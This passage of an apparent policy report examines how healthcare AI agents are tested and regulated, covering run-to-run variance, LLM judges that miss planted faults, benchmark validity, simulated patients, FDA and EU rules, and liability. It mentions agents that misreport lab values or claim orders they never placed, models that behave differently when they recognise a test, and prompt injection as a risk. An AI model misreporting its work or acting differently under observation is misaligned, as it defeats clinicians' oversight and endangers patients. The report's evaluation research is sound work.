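| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both programming agents were far more consistent than the simple formula predicts, because some tasks were much easier for them than others. Still, they failed at least once in five runs on many tasks they could sometimes complete. GPT-5.5 was also more consistent than the formula predicts on PhysicianBench, a healthcare benchmark. It passed 28% of tasks in all three runs, while the formula predicts only 10% from its single-run score of 46.3%.

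An agent's score can vary with the computing resources used in the test and from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on one benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same agent earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications. A prescription refill can also involve several, such as a record system, a pharmacy system and a messaging tool.

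A model can also make a dangerous error in one run and not in another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, gave 54 difficult emergency cases to six models from 2025, three times each. Of the 972 answers, 44 were dangerous. They came from 34 combinations of model and case, and in 31 of these, the model gave a safe answer in at least one other run. A single run would have exposed about 15 of the 34 on average (44 ÷ 3). An agent's runs have more chances to differ because it takes many more steps than these models, which only answered questions.

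### Several acceptable paths

Suppose an agent is handling a levothyroxine renewal for a patient whose last thyroid test was normal but is 13 months old, and the clinic's rule requires only a "recent" test. The agent could renew the drug for 30 days and book a test, renew it for 90 days and book a test, or ask a clinician. Many doctors would accept any of these. A benchmark with one reference trajectory would mark two of the three as wrong. A benchmark that checked only the final order might pass an agent that never opened the laboratory results.

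Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose panels of clinicians, which could define a range of acceptable trajectories but would have to update it as medical practice changes. The approach also requires realistic simulated clinics and sustained work from experts, which are both expensive. Developers could also tune their agents to the scoring rules without making the agents more useful in care.

Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In the emergency study, two physicians scored whole answers from 3 to 15, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their scores for the same answer could still differ by 3.6 points in either direction. In NOHARM, specialists rated individual actions, such as starting a named antibiotic at a stated dose. For actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.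 *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated language models' replies about mental health. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a similar scale.

Reviewers seem to agree more when they answer narrow questions about single actions, but these questions can miss problems in how the actions fit together. For example, an agent could order a suitable drug and a suitable blood test, but order the drug before the test that should have decided the dose.

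Language models also differ in how they score harm. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), several models score the same medical answers. One model's scores for social harm were 2.08 times the group's average, and another's scores for informational harm were 0.40 times the average. The benchmark uses the median score, which limits the effect of one unusual model but can't correct an error that most of the models share.

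### Can LLM judges catch dangerous actions?

Clinicians can't read thousands of trajectories for every new version of an agent, so many benchmarks rely on LLM judges. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested these judges with fault injection, using MedAgentBench and 15 added tasks about potassium and magnesium replacement.

Ghafouri began with 193 correct trajectories, 137 from real agent runs and 56 scripted. Software then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient's record number. The errors were of eight kinds. Six models that anyone can download judged the correct and faulty versions separately, with varying instructions and amounts of evidence, and gave 32,112 verdicts.

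The main measure was

discrimination = share of faulty trajectories flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. The table shows average scores for judges instructed to check each step.

| What the judge could see | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
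|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge given only the final answer can't detect a skipped blood test if the answer is the same without it. Giving judges the record system's replies helped most with detecting misreported values, because without them a judge has nothing to compare a reported potassium level against. Giving them the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching these errors, perhaps because a fluent explanation made a wrong number seem credible.

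Ghafouri also compared the judges with MedAgentBench's own grader, which uses reference answers, and with a rule-based checker that inspects each step. The table shows the percentage of errors each caught. The judges saw the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning.

| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 100 |
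| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order claimed but never placed | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All errors | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The checker and the judges' majority vote together caught 97% of the errors without using the reference answers. Hospitals need a method like this because real cases don't have reference answers. But every original trajectory had already passed both the grader and the checker, so we can't tell from this study how often either one flags correct work.

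Combining all six judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. Medical training did not ensure reliable detection either. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Some judges also identified an error but still gave a verdict of "safe". In a sample of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine explanations included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record.

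The grader also missed the same kind of problem in ordinary runs. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader had passed. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this decision.

Even a good judge would produce many false alarms if agents rarely made mistakes. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of trajectories were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. A clinic that used such a judge to monitor a good agent would spend most of its review time on cases the agent had handled correctly.

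The study covers short tasks with one error each, and it used rules rather than clinicians to assign the severity of each error. Frontier models might judge better, and Ghafouri's method would be easy to repeat with them. A hospital should ask for those results before it trusts a safety score from an LLM judge.

### How measurement errors compound

Scoring is only one place where a test can go wrong. Caban's August 2026 paper divides the evaluation of an agent into three stages: choosing the tasks, simulating the people or systems involved, and scoring the result. Each stage has a validity between 0 and 1, and the validity of the whole test can't exceed their product:

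V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(scoring).

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the useful information, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains.

Caban applied the formula to τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, which gives a task validity of 0.62. Results with simulated customers differed from those with real ones by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, which gives a simulation validity of 0.88, and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, which gives 0.80.

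Caban measures scoring validity, the third number, by agreement between raters. This number does not exist for τ-bench, which has no second rater because it scores agents with a fixed rule that compares database entries. A fixed rule can be consistent and still wrong. For example, the MedAgentBench grader passed all 38 trajectories in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. Caban could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper.

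The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a proven theorem. It multiplies quantities of different kinds, and the τ-bench figures combine a flaw in airline tasks with a simulation of retail customers. It also assumes that the stages fail independently. If one company's model writes the cases, plays the patient and judges the agent, its weaknesses could affect all three stages, and the true validity could be lower than the formula's result.

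Caban's survey of 55 papers provides firmer evidence about scoring. It found that 26 of them reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two judges who each passed 95% of cases at random would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Caban also concluded that 80% of the papers used such measures wrongly, incompletely or not at all, but that figure is less reliable because the four raters' estimates (from Caban and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%. Neither figure describes the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure.

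For safety scores, Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70, or 0.80 if the score is used to decide whether an agent goes into use. PatientAgentBench's judges came within one point of clinicians on safety 79% of the time, compared with 52% expected by chance. A rough correction for chance gives (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.56. This suggests that even one of the more careful healthcare benchmarks would fall below Caban's minimum, although the 0.56 isn't exactly the measure Caban uses.

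### Simulated patients, real records and leaked cases

A clinic can't safely try an untested agent on real patients, so testers use simulated ones. In the τ-bench study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real people and asked more questions, and they made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Similarly, a test may overstate how well a refill agent escalates cases if the simulated patient clearly lists her symptoms but a real patient would write only "same as last time please".

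Synthetic records cause a similar problem, because real charts contain old medication lists, scanned letters and contradictions that synthetic ones may lack. Privacy rules make real charts hard to obtain. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review finding that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in healthcare used real patient data. In the article, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that hospitals could share anonymised data on how staff use these tools.

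NOHARM used cases from real consultations and left in their information gaps and distracting details. When physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model performed worse. If the cases had been tidied up, the models' fluent answers would have hidden this weakness.

Once researchers publish test cases, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Wu and colleagues therefore kept some cases private. To check whether they could detect such training, they exposed two models to the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern. The safeguard works only while the private cases stay secret, and testing a model on a company's servers means sending the cases to that company.

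Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good score may show only how an agent behaves when it recognises a test.

### How other fields certify systems that rarely fail

Aviation guidance generally requires that any catastrophic failure occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is longer than anyone could fly an airliner. Regulators accept airliners without this test, so it may seem unreasonable to demand 30,000 clean trials of a refill agent.

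Besides testing the complete aircraft, aviation engineers test its parts, calculate how their failures could combine, limit the damage a faulty part can do and monitor aircraft in service. Some of these other methods would work for healthcare agents.

Testing the parts of a system separately and combining the results could save a lot of work. If an agent makes a dangerous error in at most 1 of 100 requests and a separate check misses at most 1 of 100 such errors, then at most 1 request in 10,000 leads to an undetected dangerous error. A few hundred trials of each part without a failure could support this claim. But the check must be tested on the kinds of error the agent makes, because it may be prone to the same mistakes.

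Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of a program, each written by a different programmer, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Regulators of aircraft software rely heavily on evidence that developers wrote down each requirement and traced it to the code and its tests. A language model has no line of code for "escalate if the patient reports palpitations", so regulators can't apply this method to it directly.

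Hard limits transfer best. A clinic's ordinary software can block any levothyroxine order above the patient's last approved dose, whatever the agent requests. Testers can check this simple rule thoroughly without estimating how often the agent would try to break it. The rule would prevent a double dose, but not a renewal at the usual dose for a patient whose symptoms called for a clinician.

Part of medicine's approach to drugs also applies to AI agents. Trials before approval are often too small to reveal a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000, so regulators continue to monitor drugs after they go on sale. Kaur notes that after the thalidomide disaster, medicine kept running trials but learned to match its claims to the size of the trial. If an agent made no dangerous errors in 300 cases, its vendor could do the same by reporting that the rate of such errors is probably below 1%,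 rather than reporting only that there were none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. The same question applies when only an LLM judge has checked an agent for errors.

Unlike a drug, an agent can change while this evidence accumulates. A service that handles 2,000 refills a month would need 15 months to collect 30,000 clean ones, and a new underlying model would restart the count.

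## Why hospitals, developers and regulators have not closed the gaps

Somebody has to decide to run 30,000 test refills and pay for them. A regulator could require the tests before a company sells its agent, a hospital could run them before buying one, or the developer could run them and publish the results. Each has reasons to do less, some of them good.

### Which agents count as medical devices

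The FDA's power over a piece of software depends on whether the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition. One exclusion covers administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. Another covers some software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, decision-support software must meet four criteria to qualify:

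- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result in the record;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
- it lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these rules to different agents.

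| What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Books visits or fills in billing forms | Not a device, because the work is administrative |
| Suggests a renewal to a doctor and shows the evidence | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Advises a doctor during an emergency | A device, because the doctor has too little time to check the basis |
| Recommends a treatment to a patient | A device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for some low-risk products |
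| Renews a prescription by itself | Outside the decision-support exclusion, so probably a device |

The last row describes the agents in Utah's pilots, where the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. So a hospital can't assume the FDA has reviewed an agent just because the agent does something that sounds like medical practice.

The fourth criterion concerns whether a clinician can check the agent's work, not how often she catches its errors. A company can keep many agents outside the device rules by having a clinician approve each draft, and no regulator then asks it to show that this approval catches errors. The FDA recommends that such software include a description of how its makers validated it and flag missing or unexpected data. Such a flag would help when a thyroid result fails to load, but the guidance isn't binding.

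Even when software is a device, companies can get FDA clearance without showing that it improves clinical outcomes, according to a 2025 JAMA summit report cited in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI devices. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

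Few generative AI products have reached this stage. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared one, from UpDoc, in December 2025. The product's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the care under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's product had been cleared but wasn't yet on sale.

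### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would judge each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

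The paper proposes ten kinds of ability that developers might have to test. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, describes them in detail. Several of the ten match risks that have no validated test.

| Risk | What the FDA's paper would have developers test |
|---|---|
| Missed or needless escalation | Whether the system recognises danger in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
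| Prompt injection | Whether it keeps to its task under hostile prompting |
| Unreliable confidence | Whether it admits uncertainty and defers to clinicians |
| Results that vary between runs | Whether it gives consistent results when testers repeat or reword a case |
| Tool faults and irreversible actions | Whether it notices tool errors and stops for a human before it does something permanent |
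| Unneeded access to patient data | Not among the ten |
| Authority passed between agents | Not among the ten |

Data access is omitted partly because a different part of HHS enforces the privacy law. If an agent opens the wrong parts of a chart and then places a bad order, two regulators could have jurisdiction, but neither has a test that covers both errors.

The paper also suggests that testers could compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Digital Health Insights quotes a passage on measuring how a clinician and a device perform together. If the FDA required that measurement, companies would have to show how many of an agent's errors its reviewers catch.

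The FDA does not currently require any of it. The paper is not guidance, does not change policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to its web page, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors, so a device that practises medicine could be covered by neither state licensing nor FDA regulation.

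In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation expert Adrienne Lenz (2026) notes a more basic omission. The paper calls for developers to set pass marks in advance but doesn't discuss how they should derive the requirements behind those marks. Healthcare's agent benchmarks also lack justified pass marks.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that they offered competing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. A final version could take much longer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years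 later. The law firm also notes that in the new paper the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, although it asks whether they need extra evaluation.

### Other regulators

The federal health IT office, known as ONC, certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, its rules have required makers of certified software to give customers information about the predictive AI tools they supply, including how they tested them for accuracy and fairness. The rules do not require any particular test. In December 2025, the office proposed dropping the disclosure requirement.

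Tobey and colleagues found that none of the new state laws on mental health and companion chatbots specifically addresses evaluation before launch. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act would require impact assessments and risk management for AI that plays a substantial part in decisions to provide or deny healthcare, but it doesn't specify a test for agents. Utah asks for more direct evidence through its supervised pilots, but each agreement covers only one company's service.

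The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside review. Developers must test such systems against predefined metrics and thresholds. This comes closer to a validated test than most US rules do, but developers choose both the metrics and the thresholds, and the law doesn't specify a test for agents. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying their start from August 2027 to August 2028.

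The UK has no special test for agents either. Since 2024 its device regulator, the MHRA, has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work out what evidence new products need. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that at a conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

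| Authority | Evidence it asks for | Test for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, for devices only | None, but its discussion paper lists abilities to test |
| ONC | A description of testing, for AI supplied with certified record software | None |
| Utah | Physicians' review of early cases | Phases and targets for individual pilots |
| Colorado | Impact assessment and risk management | None |
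| EU | Tests against thresholds the developer sets, once the duties apply | None |
| UK | Evidence under general device rules | None |

### Hospitals' capacity to test

When regulators don't require a test, the hospital buying an agent is the last organisation that could insist on one. The best survey data concern prediction models. In 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported on 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023. About 65% used such models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do these checks.

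No comparable survey appears to exist for agents, but the share of hospitals that test them is probably lower. A hospital can check a sepsis model by comparing its past predictions with what happened to the patients. To check an agent that handles prescription refills, the hospital needs a copy of its record system where the agent can safely place orders, and clinicians to decide what the agent should have done.

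Testing an agent is expensive. Clinicians spent 919 hours on scoring guides for the charting agent Hyperscribe, which would cost about $138,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, before computing costs or staff to run the tests. A large health system could spread this cost over dozens of clinics, but a rural hospital might spend more on the test than on the agent.

Hospitals could share the cost of building a test, but each has a reason to wait for another to pay, because they could all use the test free once it was published. Suppose a test for wrong-patient orders costs $500,000 to build and is worth $20,000 to each of 200 hospitals. The test would be worth $4 million in total, but no hospital would gain enough to build it alone.

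Some groups are trying to share the work of evaluating AI. Tobey and colleagues describe a pilot by the Health AI Partnership, led from Duke, in which a central hub helps organisations that can't evaluate AI themselves. This help is limited because a hub can write the test cases and scoring rules but can't know how a particular clinic labels its thyroid results or who reads its inbox.

### Agents that nobody approved

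A hospital also can't test an agent it doesn't know about. Low-code tools let staff build an agent by describing its steps and connecting it to data, with little programming. One health system told CHAI's work group that staff had used approved tools to build roughly three times as many agents as there were use cases that had passed formal review, so most of the agents had not been approved.

That ratio comes from one unnamed health system and compares the number of agents to the number of approved use cases. It suggests that building agents had become much faster than reviewing them. It doesn't show that two-thirds of the agents were unapproved, because a single approved use case, such as appointment reminders, might involve several agents.

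Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported in October on a survey of 250 people in charge of security or AI strategy at health organisations. Of those surveyed, 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from their IT departments. The survey also found that 28% of organisations were already using agents and 44% were testing them. It was done for Imprivata, which sells software that controls access to hospital systems and so benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved AI. The 72% covers any AI tool, including a chatbot that a nurse opens in her browser, so it isn't the share of agents that lack approval.

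An unapproved tool can cause harm without any attack. In 2024, for example, an AI meeting assistant from Otter joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A test of the assistant's summaries would probably have missed this, because the problem was who received them.

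Stricter approval could make matters worse if it is slow, because a clinic manager who has to wait six months for a review may build the agent anyway and not mention it. To reduce the review workload, CHAI's guide suggests using ordinary fixed software when a task doesn't need an agent. A program that sends the same reminder two days before every visit has few possible behaviours, so a hospital can check it quickly.

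### What developers test and publish

Developers know the most about their agents and can test them at the lowest cost. Many do, but outsiders see little of the results. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 people in the United States, including developers, physicians, a nurse practitioner and researchers. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and the transcripts were sorted by theme.

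They describe an "evaluation blind spot" in which developers measure technical performance but neglect whether an agent fits clinical work, whether clinicians trust it to the right degree and how it handles risk. A professor of medicine told them that the field doesn't yet know which metrics matter. Another physician said that nobody had done the serious evaluation needed for agents to work without human oversight, and that this evaluation would be extremely difficult when several agents work together.

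The head of a healthcare AI start-up said that before each release, a small group of physicians tries the new version and gives feedback. This is sensible and can reveal a confusing screen or an obvious mistake within days. But a small group won't try enough requests to rule out rare dangerous errors. Physicians who know they are testing the product may also check its output more carefully than they would during a busy workday.

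Another participant said that many start-ups begin with billing and prior authorization because mistakes there do little harm. That is true of many billing errors, but not of incorrect denials of coverage. Companies that treat all billing and prior authorization work as low-risk may fail to test for these denials.

The study interviewed only twenty people, so it can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. The researchers also found some participants through referrals from others. The study shares authors with the 2025 review that found an imbalance in how researchers measure agents, so the two aren't fully independent evidence. Participants said that no clinical AI worked without human oversight, but this finding dated quickly, because Utah's renewal pilot began a month after the interviews ended.

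A company has commercial reasons to keep its results private. Suppose it publishes a test in which its refill agent missed 3% of required escalations, while a competitor publishes nothing. The competitor's agent might miss 10%, but a buyer would see only the 3%. The competitor could also use the published test without having to develop its own. According to the FDA's paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the companies that make the underlying models also have "limited incentive to disclose" how they built and tested them.

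Short product cycles also make publishing less valuable. If a developer changes the underlying model every three months and a careful study takes a year, the published study will describe an agent that customers no longer use.

Contracts can also stop a hospital from sharing its test results with other hospitals. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, a practice that began with databases in the 1980s. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described health software contracts that made clinicians and hospitals responsible for errors even when the vendor knew about the fault. Since 2020, a federal rule has barred makers of certified record software from forbidding customers to discuss its safety and usability. The rule does not cover companies that sell agents but no certified record software. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often contracts for healthcare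 agents contain such terms.

### Who answers for an agent's error

If the refill agent doubles a patient's dose and she is injured, she might sue the physician whose name is on the prescription, the clinic, the agent's developer or the company that made the underlying model. Courts have had little chance to decide how these parties should share the blame.

The physician who approves the agent's work is the most exposed to liability. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law, in which a physician can be liable both for following harmful advice from AI and for ignoring good advice. They also found that developers could shift responsibility by calling their product a mere tool, and hospitals could do so by pointing to the developer's promises of autonomy.

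In MedCity News' *Agentic AI Could Push Healthcare Into a Legal Gray Area, Attorney Says*, the lawyer Lily Li says it is unclear whether malpractice insurance would cover a claim if no licensed physician took part, even when the agent made the right decision and the patient did badly. She gives a wrong refill as an example of an error that could injure or kill a patient. Some insurers may be willing to provide cover, since Doctronic said in January 2026 that it had obtained malpractice insurance for its AI.

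Liability affects testing because it determines who saves money when a test prevents an injury. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refills a year and seriously injures ten patients, at a cost of $300,000 each. A $500,000 test would let the developer prevent half of these injuries, saving $1.5 million.

| Who pays for the injuries | What the developer saves by testing | Is the test worth its cost to the developer? |
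|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all of them | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The contract leaves the developer with a fifth | $300,000 | No |
| The developer is fully liable, but only one patient in ten makes a claim | $150,000 | No |

The last row may be the most realistic for errors that leave little trace, because a patient can't make a claim against an agent's developer if she never learns that an agent wrote the order.

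Liability can discourage testing in another way. If a developer tests its agent and finds a dangerous fault, an injured patient's lawyer could use the record of that finding. A developer can avoid creating such a record by not testing, although a court might treat the failure to test as negligence. The legal risk is greatest for a company that finds a fault and sells the agent anyway, but cautious lawyers may advise against some tests altogether.

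Advertising law gives companies a modest incentive to test their products. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, advise companies to support their marketing claims with reliable tests, because the Federal Trade Commission Act and state laws may require it. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy needs evidence for that number. But it can avoid having to provide evidence about wrong-patient errors or unneeded access to data by not mentioning them in its marketing.

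### The dispute over CHAI

An industry group could solve part of the cost problem by writing tests for everyone to use. CHAI has tried this, but federal officials objected in autumn 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* relays a Politico interview in which Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us." O'Neill called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join to compete, and he wanted to correct the impression that it was a regulator. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, shared concerns about its influence.

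This argument has some merit. CHAI's backers include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and most of the leads of its agent work group came from companies. Large companies could favour tests that their own products pass, or tests so expensive that small competitors can't afford them. A voluntary standard can also become compulsory in practice. CHAI has certified two laboratories to assess AI and has issued guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. If accreditation came to depend on CHAI's tests, hospitals and any start-up that wanted to sell to them would have little choice but to use those tests.

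Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, replied that its work is voluntary and meant to inform policy, not to replace regulation. The agent framework supports this reply so far. CHAI publishes it openly, so a company can use it without joining. It also sets almost no pass marks, so it can't easily shut anyone out of the market. But a validated test needs pass marks, and the objection would become stronger if CHAI added them.

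The government could address the worry about private influence by writing tests itself. The FDA's discussion paper is a step in that direction, and Innolitics takes it to mean that the agency is open to shared benchmarks that would let reviewers compare products. Until the FDA adopts such benchmarks, hospitals that reject CHAI's list have no official alternative.

### Does testing delay useful care?

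Some people think too much testing is a greater danger than too little. In November 2025, PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on autonomous care for high blood pressure and mental health. According to the workshop report, about 120 million American adults have high blood pressure and only one in four has it under control, although the drugs are cheap and effective. If an agent could safely adjust doses for even a small share of the others, each year of delay would allow strokes that the agent might have prevented.

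Participants wanted regulators to compare AI with the care patients actually receive, which may be none, rather than with ideal care. They also doubted that companies could run a randomized trial for every version of a model. One warned that setting unrealistic standards "risks denying care to the people who need it most". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a badly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment, though it adds that rules could be badly designed in either direction.

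Comparing agents with actual care is right in principle, but showing that a refill agent is better than a hurried doctor requires counting the errors of both on similar patients. The comparison can also be used to justify giving poorer patients less reliable care. PHTI reports that well-funded hospitals may expect local validation while others accept weaker evidence because their patients have worse alternatives. The hospitals that accept weaker evidence are also the least able to notice when an agent fails. Some participants therefore wanted agreed minimum standards, because they thought it would be hard to build confidence without them.

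One compromise is to allow an agent into use with less evidence and then monitor it closely. The FDA asks in its paper whether this would be acceptable, and the FDA (2026) linked the paper to a government priority of bringing new medical products to market faster. Innolitics strongly favours the idea, partly because the cost of studies before launch can bankrupt a company. It also argues that monitoring can find failures that no earlier study would predict. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound.

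Accepting later evidence works only if the monitoring after launch works. Several of the risks that appear after launch have no accepted monitoring method, and voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered to accept later evidence for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. If the agency accepted later evidence for agents, it would need the power and the will to withdraw a product whose later results were bad.

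PHTI's workshop also covered a way to test less often. A company would prove once that its rules for adjusting doses are safe, and later products that use the same rules would only have to show that they follow them. This could save a lot of work for fixed software. But when an agent gets a new language model, it may follow the same rules less reliably, so the company would still have to repeat the tests of whether the agent stops, asks and escalates when it should.

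The argument against delaying AI agents for testing is strongest for large trials, which take years and may finish after the product they tested is outdated. It is much weaker for tests in simulated patient records, because a developer could probably check within weeks whether its agent confuses two patients with the same name.
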